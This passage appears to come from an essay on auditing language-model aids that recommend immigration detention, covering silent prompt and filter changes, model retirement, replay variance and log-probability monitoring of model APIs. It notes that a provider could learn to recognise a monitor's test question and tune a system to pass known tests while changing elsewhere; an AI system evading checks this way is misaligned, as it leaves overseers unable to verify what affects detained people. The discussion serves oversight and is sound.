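A language model that recommends detention or release would have many more settings than a points system. The most obvious is the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives the model before it receives a case. Adding "if in doubt, recommend detention" could have the same effect as lowering a cut-off without changing any number.

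*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists other parts that a provider can change without changing the model, including the filters that block some answers, the documents the system looks up, and the rules for choosing which model handles a request. An archive of a language-model aid would have to include all of them.

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the system they were using was the one the company had tested. Outsiders may not be able to tell from the model's name either, since DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it changed through ten documented releases.

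Even if an agency saves its prompt and every case file, it may be unable to replay the cases on the old version because the provider has retired the model. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, although Amazon planned to offer it until September. Fixing the random seed, a number that controls the chance element in a model's answers, makes answers from one version more repeatable but doesn't keep that version available.

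The hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available, so an auditor can confirm that the model has not changed. An agency could also run a downloadable model on its own computers and keep a copy.

Replays would still vary from run to run. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are so borderline that the model recommends detention half the time. The total number of detention recommendations would typically differ by about 5 between two replays with identical settings, and sometimes by more than 10. An effect of 250 would be obvious, but an auditor looking for a small effect would have to run each case many times.

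Outsiders can detect some changes cheaply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 online model services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the possible first pieces of its reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something about the system has changed. The researchers found 37 suspected changes and estimated that monitoring one service this way costs about 14 cents a year.

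In laboratory tests, the method usually detected even a single step of additional training. But only 23% of the services reachable through one large marketplace supplied the probabilities it needs. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a provider could learn to recognise the test question. *You've Changed* (2025) presents another detection method with a similar limit. It can show that a model has changed, but not why an application built on that model behaves differently.

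Prompt changes are a particular gap in these checks. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X three times. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt changes among those a monitor should look for, but its controlled tests covered extra training, deleted weights and random noise, not edited prompts.

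A government agency would probably write its own prompt for a decision aid and keep it in its own software. Outsiders who tested the same model through the provider's public service would never encounter that prompt, so their tests would not reveal whether the agency had rewritten it.

A better check would be to run the agency's complete system every week on a fixed set of several hundred old cases and publish how often it makes each recommendation. Some of the cases should stay secret because, as Abraham and Bucknall warn, providers may tune a system to do well on a known test while it changes elsewhere. None of these studies tested such a check on a language model that advises on detention. It is also unknown whether staff would notice if the model's written reasons changed. Green's evidence on explanations suggests that persuasive reasons could make bad advice harder to reject.

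### Who can reverse a change?

Detecting a change does little for the people affected if nobody can undo it. The Boston hospital repaired its thyroid alert the day after a researcher noticed the fault, because the people who found it worked with the people who could fix it, and everyone wanted the alert to work.

Outsiders have much less power. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes to their models, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. Even a court order may not be enough, since ICE's New York office was still using the altered RCA more than seven months after a federal judge's injunction.

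Disclosure rules alone would not close this gap. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a public notice within a fixed time for a change to a prompt, filter or other component, and a new safety evaluation for a large change in what a model can do, but neither step would bring back the old version.

An agency could agree in advance that if a replay shows new settings raising detention recommendations by more than, say, 5 percentage points, the old settings stay in force until an outside body approves the new ones. In the invented audit the increase was 25 points, so this rule would have blocked the new settings before they affected anyone. A trigger based on the replay is better than one based on total detention recommendations, because a riskier group of arrests can raise the total without any change to the tool.

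The outside body would need to be able to approve urgent corrections quickly. A slow approval process could have delayed ICE's 2013 correction for expedited removal by months. The body would also need authority to review staff decisions, because supervisors could override the restored settings.
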